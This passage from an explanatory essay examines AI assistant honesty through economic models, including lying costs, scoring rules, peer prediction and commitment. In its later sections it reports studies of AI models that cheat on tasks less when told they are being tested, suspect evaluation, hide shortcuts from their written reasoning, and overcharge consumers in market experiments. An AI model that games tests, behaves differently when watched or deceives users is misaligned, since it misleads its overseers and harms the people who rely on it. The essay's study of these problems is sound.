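| 0.46 (Chen) | 5.1% | 94.3% | 49% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 93.5% | 40% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

Agreement between two models should be stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, because two models that are both wrong could still disagree. In practice, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong answers. The figure was higher for more accurate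 models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its origin.

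Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Using a standard formula, Kohli calculated that the nine judges' correlated votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would be right 99.99% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Combining models also had limits on the Colombian law test, which has clearer answers. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

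Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often the whole group fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all the models failed on the same 17 (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations implied only about 2%. No method that takes a vote among these models or picks one of their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

Asking the same model again is also a weak check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied 50 repeated answers per question. On graduate-level science questions, the older model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the questions. That answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

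A second model is much more useful when it consults evidence that the first model cannot change. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write and check research papers, including one that audits citations. The researchers planted citations to the wrong papers, and in all three repetitions the agent flagged every planted citation and none of the untouched ones. It only had to compare a sentence with a source, so it did not need to remember the right answer. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but this kind of check would address the unsupported citations in AI Overviews.

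Users who have no source to check a claim against can ask two models about the claim and its opposite in separate conversations. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues used such contradictions to detect errors that models shared, without knowing the right answers. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. It misses errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

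### Competition between biased providers

Models may also differ because their providers want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can benefit from such differences. In their example, a doctor consults assistants sponsored by rival drug companies. Each assistant's goals include both helping patients recover and getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

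Suppose two assistants with different sponsors advise a doctor who is choosing between two drugs. Each assistant's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average bonus is 0.1 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average payoff ranks the drugs as the doctor does, even though each assistant is biased toward its sponsor's drug. Collina and colleagues generalize this condition by requiring that some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs match the user's payoff to within ε, apart from a constant. They prove that the user then does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned assistant, provided such an assistant could lead the user to the best choice.

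The proof starts from an equilibrium and has one provider switch to the answers that are best for the user. The user then learns the best choice and makes it, whichever provider switches. No provider can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise either. That average is almost the same as the user's payoff, so the user can gain almost nothing from the switch and must already have been close to the best outcome.

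The result depends on the assistants' biases cancelling out. If both assistants favour the same drug, the average includes the full bonus of 0.2 for that drug. The closest match to the doctor's payoff then has an ε of 0.1, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.2, which is as large as the bias. Flattery is a shared bias. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user's opinion, so asking several assistants would not remove it.

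Collina and colleagues also assume that every provider has the same information and commits to a known way of answering, and that the user responds perfectly. Their theorem therefore covers providers whose interests conflict, but not providers who all lack the same information. When providers don't commit to a way of answering, communication can break down, as it did in Minozzi and Woon's experiment with competing senders.

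In another version of the model, the user tests all the assistants and then uses only the best one. Providers therefore compete to be chosen, and the user again does nearly as well as with an aligned assistant. This result doesn't assume that an aligned assistant could lead the user to the best choice. But the user must be able to measure how good each assistant's advice is, which is hardest when nobody can check the answers.

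## Penalties for false claims during training

Nobody will check what the assistant says about the hydrangea, but graders may have scored thousands of similar answers during the model's training. If false answers lowered its score, the model may have learned to avoid them, and that habit can last after the grading stops. Economists have studied similar senders of information, who lose something by making a false statement even if nobody acts on it.

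### How a lying cost changes cheap talk

A *lying cost* is a loss that the sender bears for a false statement itself, whatever the user then does. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the fertiliser example, suppose the assistant states an amount m for a plant that needs θ. Its payoff is now

$$-(y-\theta-b)^2 - k\,(m-\theta)^2,$$

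where y is the user's purchase, b is the bias and k sets the price of lying. If k is 0, talk is cheap again. If k is 1, overstating the need by 0.2 costs the assistant as much as a purchase that misses its ideal by 0.2.

Let b be 0.3, which is too large for cheap talk to carry any information. With a lying cost, the assistant can still make different claims for different plants. Suppose it raises its claim just enough to make the user buy ε more. It gains about 2bε from the larger purchase. If m′ is the rate at which claims rise with need, the larger lie costs it an extra 2k(m − θ)m′ε. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

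$$m' = \frac{b}{k\,(m-\theta)}.$$

When k is 1, in the solution to this equation, the assistant claims about 0.55 for a plant that needs 0.30. A user who knows the pattern buys 0.30. The assistant would do worse by telling the truth, because the user would read "0.30" as an inflated claim about a plant that needs only 0.11. Even a sender that dislikes lying therefore has to exaggerate when users expect it.

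The assistant can't claim more than a whole sack, so it recommends a whole sack for every plant that needs more than about 0.60 of one, and the user buys 0.80. The user's average squared error is about 0.005, compared with 0.083 under cheap talk. These figures are an illustration calculated from Kartik's equations. Kartik proves that, for this version of the model, the equilibria he studies are informative whenever the bias b is below k + 1/4. Under cheap talk the limit is 1/4, so at a bias of 0.3, any k above 0.05 makes these equilibria informative.

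Credulous users, who believe every claim, can create a similar penalty. The shop does not want anyone to buy more than θ + b, so it loses by claiming more than that to them. This limits how far it exaggerates to everyone else. Most of the language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues announced exactly θ + b, the best claim to make to a credulous user.

### Trained dispositions and fines

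Kartik's examples of lying costs include audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records and people's own aversion to lying. A provider that risks a lawsuit faces the first kind, but its expected penalty dS is close to zero for most answers. The model itself pays no fines. Its substitute for a lying cost is a *trained disposition*, a tendency to avoid the kinds of statements that lowered its score during training. This tendency can affect answers that no user will check, because the checking happened before the model was released.

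A fine applies to any false claim that is caught, even on a subject nobody anticipated. A trained disposition to avoid false claims depends on how well the model generalizes from its training questions and on which errors the graders could recognize. If they missed plausible errors about hydrangeas, the model may have learned to make its errors plausible. Later training can also weaken the disposition, as RLHF did when the shopping assistant began to invent product features. The provider also chooses how strong to make the disposition, whereas a court sets the fine.

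### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Some false claims originate before any grading, when a model learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

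Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average, which is better than 0 however small p is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so this incentive can shape even a model that never trained on the tests.

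Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its graders score answers from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 under their instructions, while a fair answer with some invented facts earns 5 or 6.

Ranking models by the share of questions they answer correctly can favour one whose answers are less reliable. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. When it answered, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

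### Making errors cost more than silence

The remedy is to subtract a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

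For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should say "I don't know". Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and none for an error creates the same incentive.

The hydrangea's owner has the same threshold, because the owner gains 1 from a correct cut and loses 3 from a wrong one. A well-calibrated assistant trained with this penalty would say the plant is safe to prune only when the owner should prune it. But the stakes differ for other users. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a capacity limit for an elevator, and the elevator claim needs a much higher threshold.

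They therefore propose *open-rubric* tests, in which each question includes its scoring rule. To find out whether such tests would encourage developers to reduce errors, they applied a simple check to four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it responded "I don't know".

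| Model | Right answers, ordinary test: no check | With check | Score with a stated penalty of 1: no check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also removed some right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, the check improved every score. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, though there the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

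The experiment shows which method a developer would choose, but nobody trained a model on open-rubric questions. Stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so an assistant usually has to guess how much an error would matter.

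### How often leading models guess

Models have become much better at tests that penalize errors. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though the new version omits questions that had become too easy.

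Fable was right on 79% of questions, so its net score of 67 means that it was wrong on about 12% and gave no full answer to the other 9%. When it committed to an answer, it was right about 87% of the time. But it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right, compared with only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the previous set of questions, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but its net score of 20 implies that it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions.

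Which model is best depends on how bad a wrong answer would be for the user. Suppose a cautious model gets 65% of questions right and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or 1.4% of all questions. With a penalty of 1, it scores 63.6, below Fable's 67. With the hydrangea owner's penalty of 3, it scores 60.8 and Fable scores 43.

Declining to answer does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, gave wrong answers to 8% of the questions it did not get right, the third-lowest rate. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

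Models still make errors on easy questions too. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Comparing two answers to the same question could expose some of these errors, because a model that is only sometimes wrong may contradict itself.

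### Scoring stated confidence

An assistant can tell users more by giving its confidence than by choosing between an answer and silence. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading these statements so that the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence. In the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated confidence z and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the true confidence is p, the expected penalty is

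$$p(1-z)^2+(1-p)z^2=p(1-p)+(z-p)^2.$$

The last term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when z equals p. A model that is 70% sure has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it says "70%" and 0.25 if it says "50%" or "90%". Another proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Next-word prediction applies this rule to every word, which Kalai and colleagues cite as a reason models tend to be calibrated before later training.

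Calibration alone is a weak target because a model can achieve it without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its average penalty under the quadratic rule is 0.21. If it instead separated its answers into two equally large groups, one 90% right and the other 50% right, and stated those confidences, its average penalty would be 0.17. The rule therefore also rewards a model for separating its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

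These rules assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the hydrangea is safe, and the owner prunes if it says at least 75%. Saying "75%" adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected penalty. If the assistant gains more than that when the owner prunes, it does better by exaggerating. With a gain of 0.01, it would say "75%" whenever its confidence is between 65% and 75%. An owner who knew this, and thought every level in that range equally likely, would treat "75%" as about 70% and not prune.

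The provider can reduce the problem by increasing the penalty relative to the gain. If the penalty were 100 times larger, exaggeration would benefit the model over a range of one percentage point instead of ten. But this works only if the provider knows what else the model gains from being believed, for example through training on user ratings or by winning work with a confident forecast.

### Penalties without known answers

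The methods so far need somebody who eventually learns the truth. *Peer prediction* replaces the answer key with the answers of other participants. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, first estimates how likely another participant is to give a certain answer. It then reads the answer that is up for grading and estimates again. The grade is

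$$\log P(\text{other's answer}\mid\text{graded answer})-\log P(\text{other's answer}).$$

It is positive if the graded answer helped the expert predict the other one.

Suppose two assistants independently examine a hydrangea that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each judges it correctly 80% of the time. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If one honestly reports "safe," the expert's estimate that the other will say "safe" rises from 0.5 to 0.68. An honest assistant's average grade, using natural logarithms, is about 0.07. If it reports the opposite of its judgment while the other stays honest, the average falls to about −0.21.

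Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is a best reply when everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. They also prove that honesty is approximately a best reply when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs come from the same population.

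To test peer prediction, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction grades, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. The result is encouraging for questions that a model can answer more accurately than its graders, but the researchers had created the deception themselves and knew that the model could give honest answers.

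*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reward. Several models judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the method multiplies the number of answers both accept by the number both reject. It then subtracts the number only the first judge accepts times the number only the second accepts. If both accept five answers, both reject three, and each accepts one that the other rejects, the result is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. A judge that accepts everything gets 0, however often the other agrees. The reward multiplies the results from two separate batches of questions.

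Under this rule, no judge can do better than by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the questions are similar, that each judge uses the same strategy for all of them, and that the judges' opinions are related only through the truth. In tests with three judges of about 7 billion parameters each, adjusting their answers by this reward raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. The alternatives also used majority votes, so voting alone does not explain the gains.

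The last condition is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues argue that their judges are independent because they run separately, but separate models often make the same mistakes, as the studies of correlated errors found. If two assistants have both wrongly learned that a certain hydrangea flowers on new growth, each can predict the other better by repeating the mistake. Peer prediction then rewards them for honestly reporting a false belief. Deliberate coordination is also a problem, because the theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover only a participant who deceives alone.

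### Penalties that discourage admissions

A penalty for admitting a behavior, rather than for the behavior itself, can also make a model less informative. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, such as copying an answer it was supposed to work out, and mentions 60 of them in its written reasoning. If a penalty on each mention teaches it to mention only 20, its admissions fall by two thirds, even if it still takes all 100 shortcuts. Anyone who counted only the admissions would conclude that training had made the model take fewer shortcuts.

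In the terms of Kartik's model, this penalty is a cost of telling the truth. The AI system can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it, and the second option lets it keep any reward from the shortcut.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a method meant to let a model admit failures without losing the reward for its answer. The model first answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards this confession only for honesty, and the result does not affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a model earns 1 for an answer it reached by an undetected shortcut, and an honest confession earns 0.5. If confessing cancelled the first reward, the model would lose 0.5 overall by admitting the shortcut. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 and gains 0.5.

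OpenAI found that a version of GPT-5 trained this way often confessed to faults it had left out of its main answer, although the training improved its honesty only modestly. If the grader cannot recognize a false confession, the model can earn the extra 0.5 by reporting that it did nothing wrong.

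## Knowing the model's answering policy in advance

In the fertiliser game, the assistant chooses what to say after seeing what the plant needs, but training has already settled how a deployed language model will answer. Anyone who knew the model's policy could work out how much evidence each answer provides. Economists call a sender *committed* if it is bound in advance to a known rule for what to say in each state. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out which rule a self-interested sender would choose.

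### A shopping assistant that commits

Suppose a pair of hiking boots suits 30% of users, and a shopping assistant can tell from the conversation which users those are. The assistant earns 1 for each sale. A user gains 1 from buying boots that suit them and loses 1 from buying boots that don't, so users buy if the chance that the boots suit them is at least half.

Without commitment, the assistant is in the same position as Alice the seller. It recommends the boots to everybody, so users still think the chance is 30% and nobody buys.

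Now suppose the assistant is bound to a rule that users know. It recommends the boots to everyone they suit and to 3/7 of the others. Out of 100 users, 60 get a recommendation, and the boots suit 30 of them. Half of the recommendations are right, so all 60 buy.

No other rule leads to more sales. If a share s of users hear a recommendation, and the boots suit a share x of those users, then sx is the share of all users who hear a recommendation and whom the boots suit. The boots suit only 0.3 of all users, so sx cannot exceed 0.3. Users buy only if x is at least 0.5, so s can be at most 0.6 when they buy.

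The recommendation is informative, since the assistant makes it 7/3 times as often to users the boots suit as to users they don't suit. Users who don't get the recommendation learn for certain that the boots are wrong for them. But 30 buyers gain 1 and 30 lose 1, so users as a group are no better off than if they had never asked. A fully honest rule would have given them a total gain of 30 but halved sales. Commitment makes the assistant's recommendations believable, but the assistant uses that credibility entirely to sell more boots.

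Users keep some of the benefit if the assistant doesn't know how cautious they are. Suppose half of them, like the hydrangea's owner, lose 3 from a bad choice and buy only if a recommendation is at least 75% likely to be right. If the assistant keeps its old rule, only the less cautious half buy, and it sells 30 pairs of boots. If it instead recommends the boots to only 1/7 of unsuited users, its recommendations are right 75% of the time, everyone who receives one buys, and it sells 40 pairs. Less cautious users then gain 0.2 each on average.

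Competition also helps, because if several shops sell the same boots and users know each shop's rule, they will go to the shop that misleads them least. Collina and colleagues assumed that providers commit to known rules in this way when they proved that competing providers can serve a user well.

This works only if the assistant keeps following its rule. Once users believe the assistant, it could sell 100 pairs instead of 60 by recommending the boots to everyone. A language model therefore counts as committed to a policy only if outsiders can test it, the tests resemble real use, the policy stays fixed across updates, and the business that deploys it doesn't change its answers with hidden instructions.

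### Can outsiders test it?

Anyone with an account can test a released assistant. A tester could invent 100 customers whom the boots don't suit and count how many times the assistant recommends them. If the true rate is 3/7, the count will usually fall between 33 and 53. That range is narrow enough to rule out an assistant that recommends the boots to everyone, but too wide to determine whether a user should buy them. After a recommendation, the justified belief that the boots suit the user is 0.56 if the rate is 33% and 0.45 if it is 53%.

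Outsiders need the company's permission to see more than the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an internal risk report by Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a company with a veto is like Alice with her laboratory report, because when no review appears, the public cannot tell whether anybody wrote one.

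The nonprofit research lab Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to study the company's alignment tests for six weeks, starting in December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will be able to read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and may state publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but this matters less to users because they never talk to those models.

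### Do the tests resemble use?

A model might answer differently when it detects signs of a test. Its policy would still be fixed, but testers would see only the answers it gives in tests. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends the boots to 10% of unsuited users in tests and 60% in real use. A user who relied on the test results would be 81% confident that recommended boots were suitable, when only 42% confidence was justified.

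The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that models commonly suspect they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng summarises the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

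Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it is behaving well because it is being tested. The same summary reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the institute's report.

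The 96% figure measures only how often the model suspected a test while being tested. If it suspected a test equally often with real users, the suspicion could not make it treat testers and users differently. A model can also consider the possibility without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measurement by Anthropic that comes closer to capturing an effect. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside Mythos 5.2 indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much.

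*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative, measures the change for a related model in a small experiment. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

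Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models working as agents all responded worse to warnings and restrictions in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results significantly, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions, but telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. Test designers should therefore hide a test's purpose, which may matter more than hiding that it is a test.

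Making a test look like real use is hard when the test has to simulate a rare, dangerous situation, and much easier when it asks for everyday advice. A tester who asks about hiking boots can type exactly what a customer would type, from an ordinary account. The evidence on evaluation awareness therefore casts much more doubt on claims about how models behave in dangerous situations than on counts of bad recommendations.

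### Does the policy stay fixed?

A test result applies only to the version tested. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 cheated at very different rates on the same task, though their names suggest a minor update. Further training can also make a model less honest, as RLHF did with Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. A user who thought a claim was 30% likely to be true before the assistant made it could justifiably have raised that to 76% if the original version made the claim, but only to 38% if the retrained version did. A user who had tested the original version and kept buying after the retraining would have lost money on average.

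Researchers deal with this by naming the exact version they used. A user of a consumer app often knows only the product's name, and the provider can replace the model behind it without notice. The old version's test results and track record then no longer apply.

### Can hidden instructions change it?

A business that deploys a general-purpose model usually adds its own instructions, which users don't see. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that telling models to maximise their own payoff barely changed their messages, but the models in that study were reporting an abstract number. In experiments that resembled a market, one sentence of instructions made a large difference.

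Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied *credence goods*, services whose buyers cannot judge what they needed. A car owner, for example, may never learn whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Each market had four experts and four consumers. A consumer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal odds, and having it solved was worth 10. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap treatment cost 2 and solved only the small problem. The experts posted a price for each treatment. Consumers then either picked an expert or stayed out of the market and collected 1.6. Only the expert learned which problem a consumer had.

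Erlei compared three sets of rules. With no protection, experts could give too little or too much treatment, or charge the high price for the cheap treatment. Under *verifiability*, consumers could see which treatment they received, so experts had to charge the matching price. Under *liability*, experts had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

In theory, verifiability lets experts use their prices to commit to choosing the right treatment. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, and so has no reason to choose the wrong one. Competition should push every expert toward such prices.

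Erlei first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play all eight roles. With no protection, an expert instructed to maximise its own payoff undertreated and overcharged its consumers. An expert instructed to maximise the total payoff of both sides, or to care only about fairness, was mostly honest. But consumers couldn't see these instructions, and none approached an expert, honest or dishonest, unless there was liability.

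Human consumers were more trusting. With no protection, 66% approached human experts, and between 44% and 50% approached AI experts instructed to maximise their own payoff. The AI experts cheated, so consumers lost by trusting them. In one version, the four consumers together earned 3.58, when they could have earned 6.4 by approaching no expert. With human experts they earned 7.4.

The AI's prices did not constrain its choice of treatment as they should have. When Erlei gave it data from the human markets, it learned to charge 4 and 8, which earned it the same profit on either treatment. Under verifiability, consumers then approached it as often as they approached human experts, but it gave all of these consumers the cheap treatment.

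### What disclosure changed

In the last experiment, human experts could let the AI set prices and choose treatments, and most did. In some markets, the AI always maximised the expert's payoff. In others, experts could choose its objective, and just over half of those who used it chose one that also took the consumer into account. The 610 consumers always saw whether an expert had used the AI, but only some saw its objective.

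The table gives *efficiency*, the total income of everyone in the market as a share of the most they could have earned. Efficiency would be 0.27 if all consumers stayed out of the market. The last two columns give the average income per person with no protection.

| Objective of the AI | Efficiency: no protection | Efficiency: verifiability | Efficiency: liability | Consumer's income | Expert's income |
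|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, disclosed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, concealed | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, disclosed | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, concealed | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Without protection, disclosing the objectives experts chose for the AI raised efficiency from 0.52 to 0.74, above the 0.61 that Erlei measured in human-only markets. When the objectives were hidden, the gain disappeared, even though experts had chosen from the same options. Under liability, the differences were not statistically significant, since experts had to solve the problem whatever the AI's objective was.

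Disclosure worked mainly by changing which AI consumers chose. With no protection, the share who chose a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Disclosure without a choice of objectives only deterred people, and the share who approached an expert fell from 70% to 56%.

With no protection, experts earned most when the AI had a selfish objective and consumers didn't know it. Those consumers earned 1.2 on average, less than if they had stayed away. Experts therefore have a reason to oppose disclosure or to disclose a false objective. They couldn't disclose a false one in the experiment, because Erlei guaranteed that every disclosed objective was real. He expects that without regulation, consumers would treat such statements as cheap talk, since every expert would claim to care about the customer. The experts also didn't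 know that consumers might see their choices, so none of them chose an objective to impress consumers.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found similar results on the main point with a newer model, GPT-5.1, which played every role in the markets. Experts given a selfish objective or none at all tried to cheat where they could. Instructing them to care about the other side nearly eliminated dishonesty in single encounters.

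### Published behaviour specifications

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are something like published objectives, since they describe how the companies want their models to behave. A company that publishes such a document is trying to commit itself, but the document alone doesn't bind it. Training may fail to produce the described behaviour, and the company can revise the text.

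A model's stated objective also leaves much of its answering policy unspecified. When instructed to maximise the total payoff, Erlei's AI was honest under verifiability but overcharged in 92% of cases under liability. Both behaviours fit the objective, because overcharging moves money from the consumer to the seller without changing the total. A consumer who knew the objective still needed to know how often the AI overcharged.

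Specifications would be more credible if they contained claims that a test could refute. Under the constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. Anthropic's 43% figure is relevant here, though it doesn't show whether the changed choices were worse. For the shopping assistant, a testable claim might be that a named version, with the shop's full instructions, recommends the boots to at most 10% of the people they don't suit. If that is true and the assistant recommends the boots to everyone they do suit, a shopper who gets the recommendation can be at least 81% confident that the boots suit them.

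A false claim about a policy is much easier to catch than a false answer. Someone who buys one bad pair of boots may not realise that the recommendation was at fault. But if the assistant recommends the boots to everybody, a test with 100 invented customers will produce 100 bad recommendations instead of about 10. The detection rate d, which is close to zero for most single answers, could be close to 1 for the policy. A fine for a false specification could then deter the provider even if nobody penalised individual answers. Somebody would have to run the tests, and a law or contract would have to penalise the provider if they showed the specification to be false.

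### Advertising in assistants

Advertising gives providers a direct reason to slant shopping advice, and it has grown quickly. OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for adults on its free tier and its cheaper Go subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were using the ad system and its revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme covered 89 countries in October.

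OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* lists this as one of five principles, which also bar OpenAI from selling conversations to advertisers. The ads appear outside the main answer and are labeled as sponsored, according to *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper from NAI, an advertising industry body. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out from the conversation what the user wants, and an auction helps decide which ad appears. EconoTimes reports that this system runs separately from the one that writes the answers.

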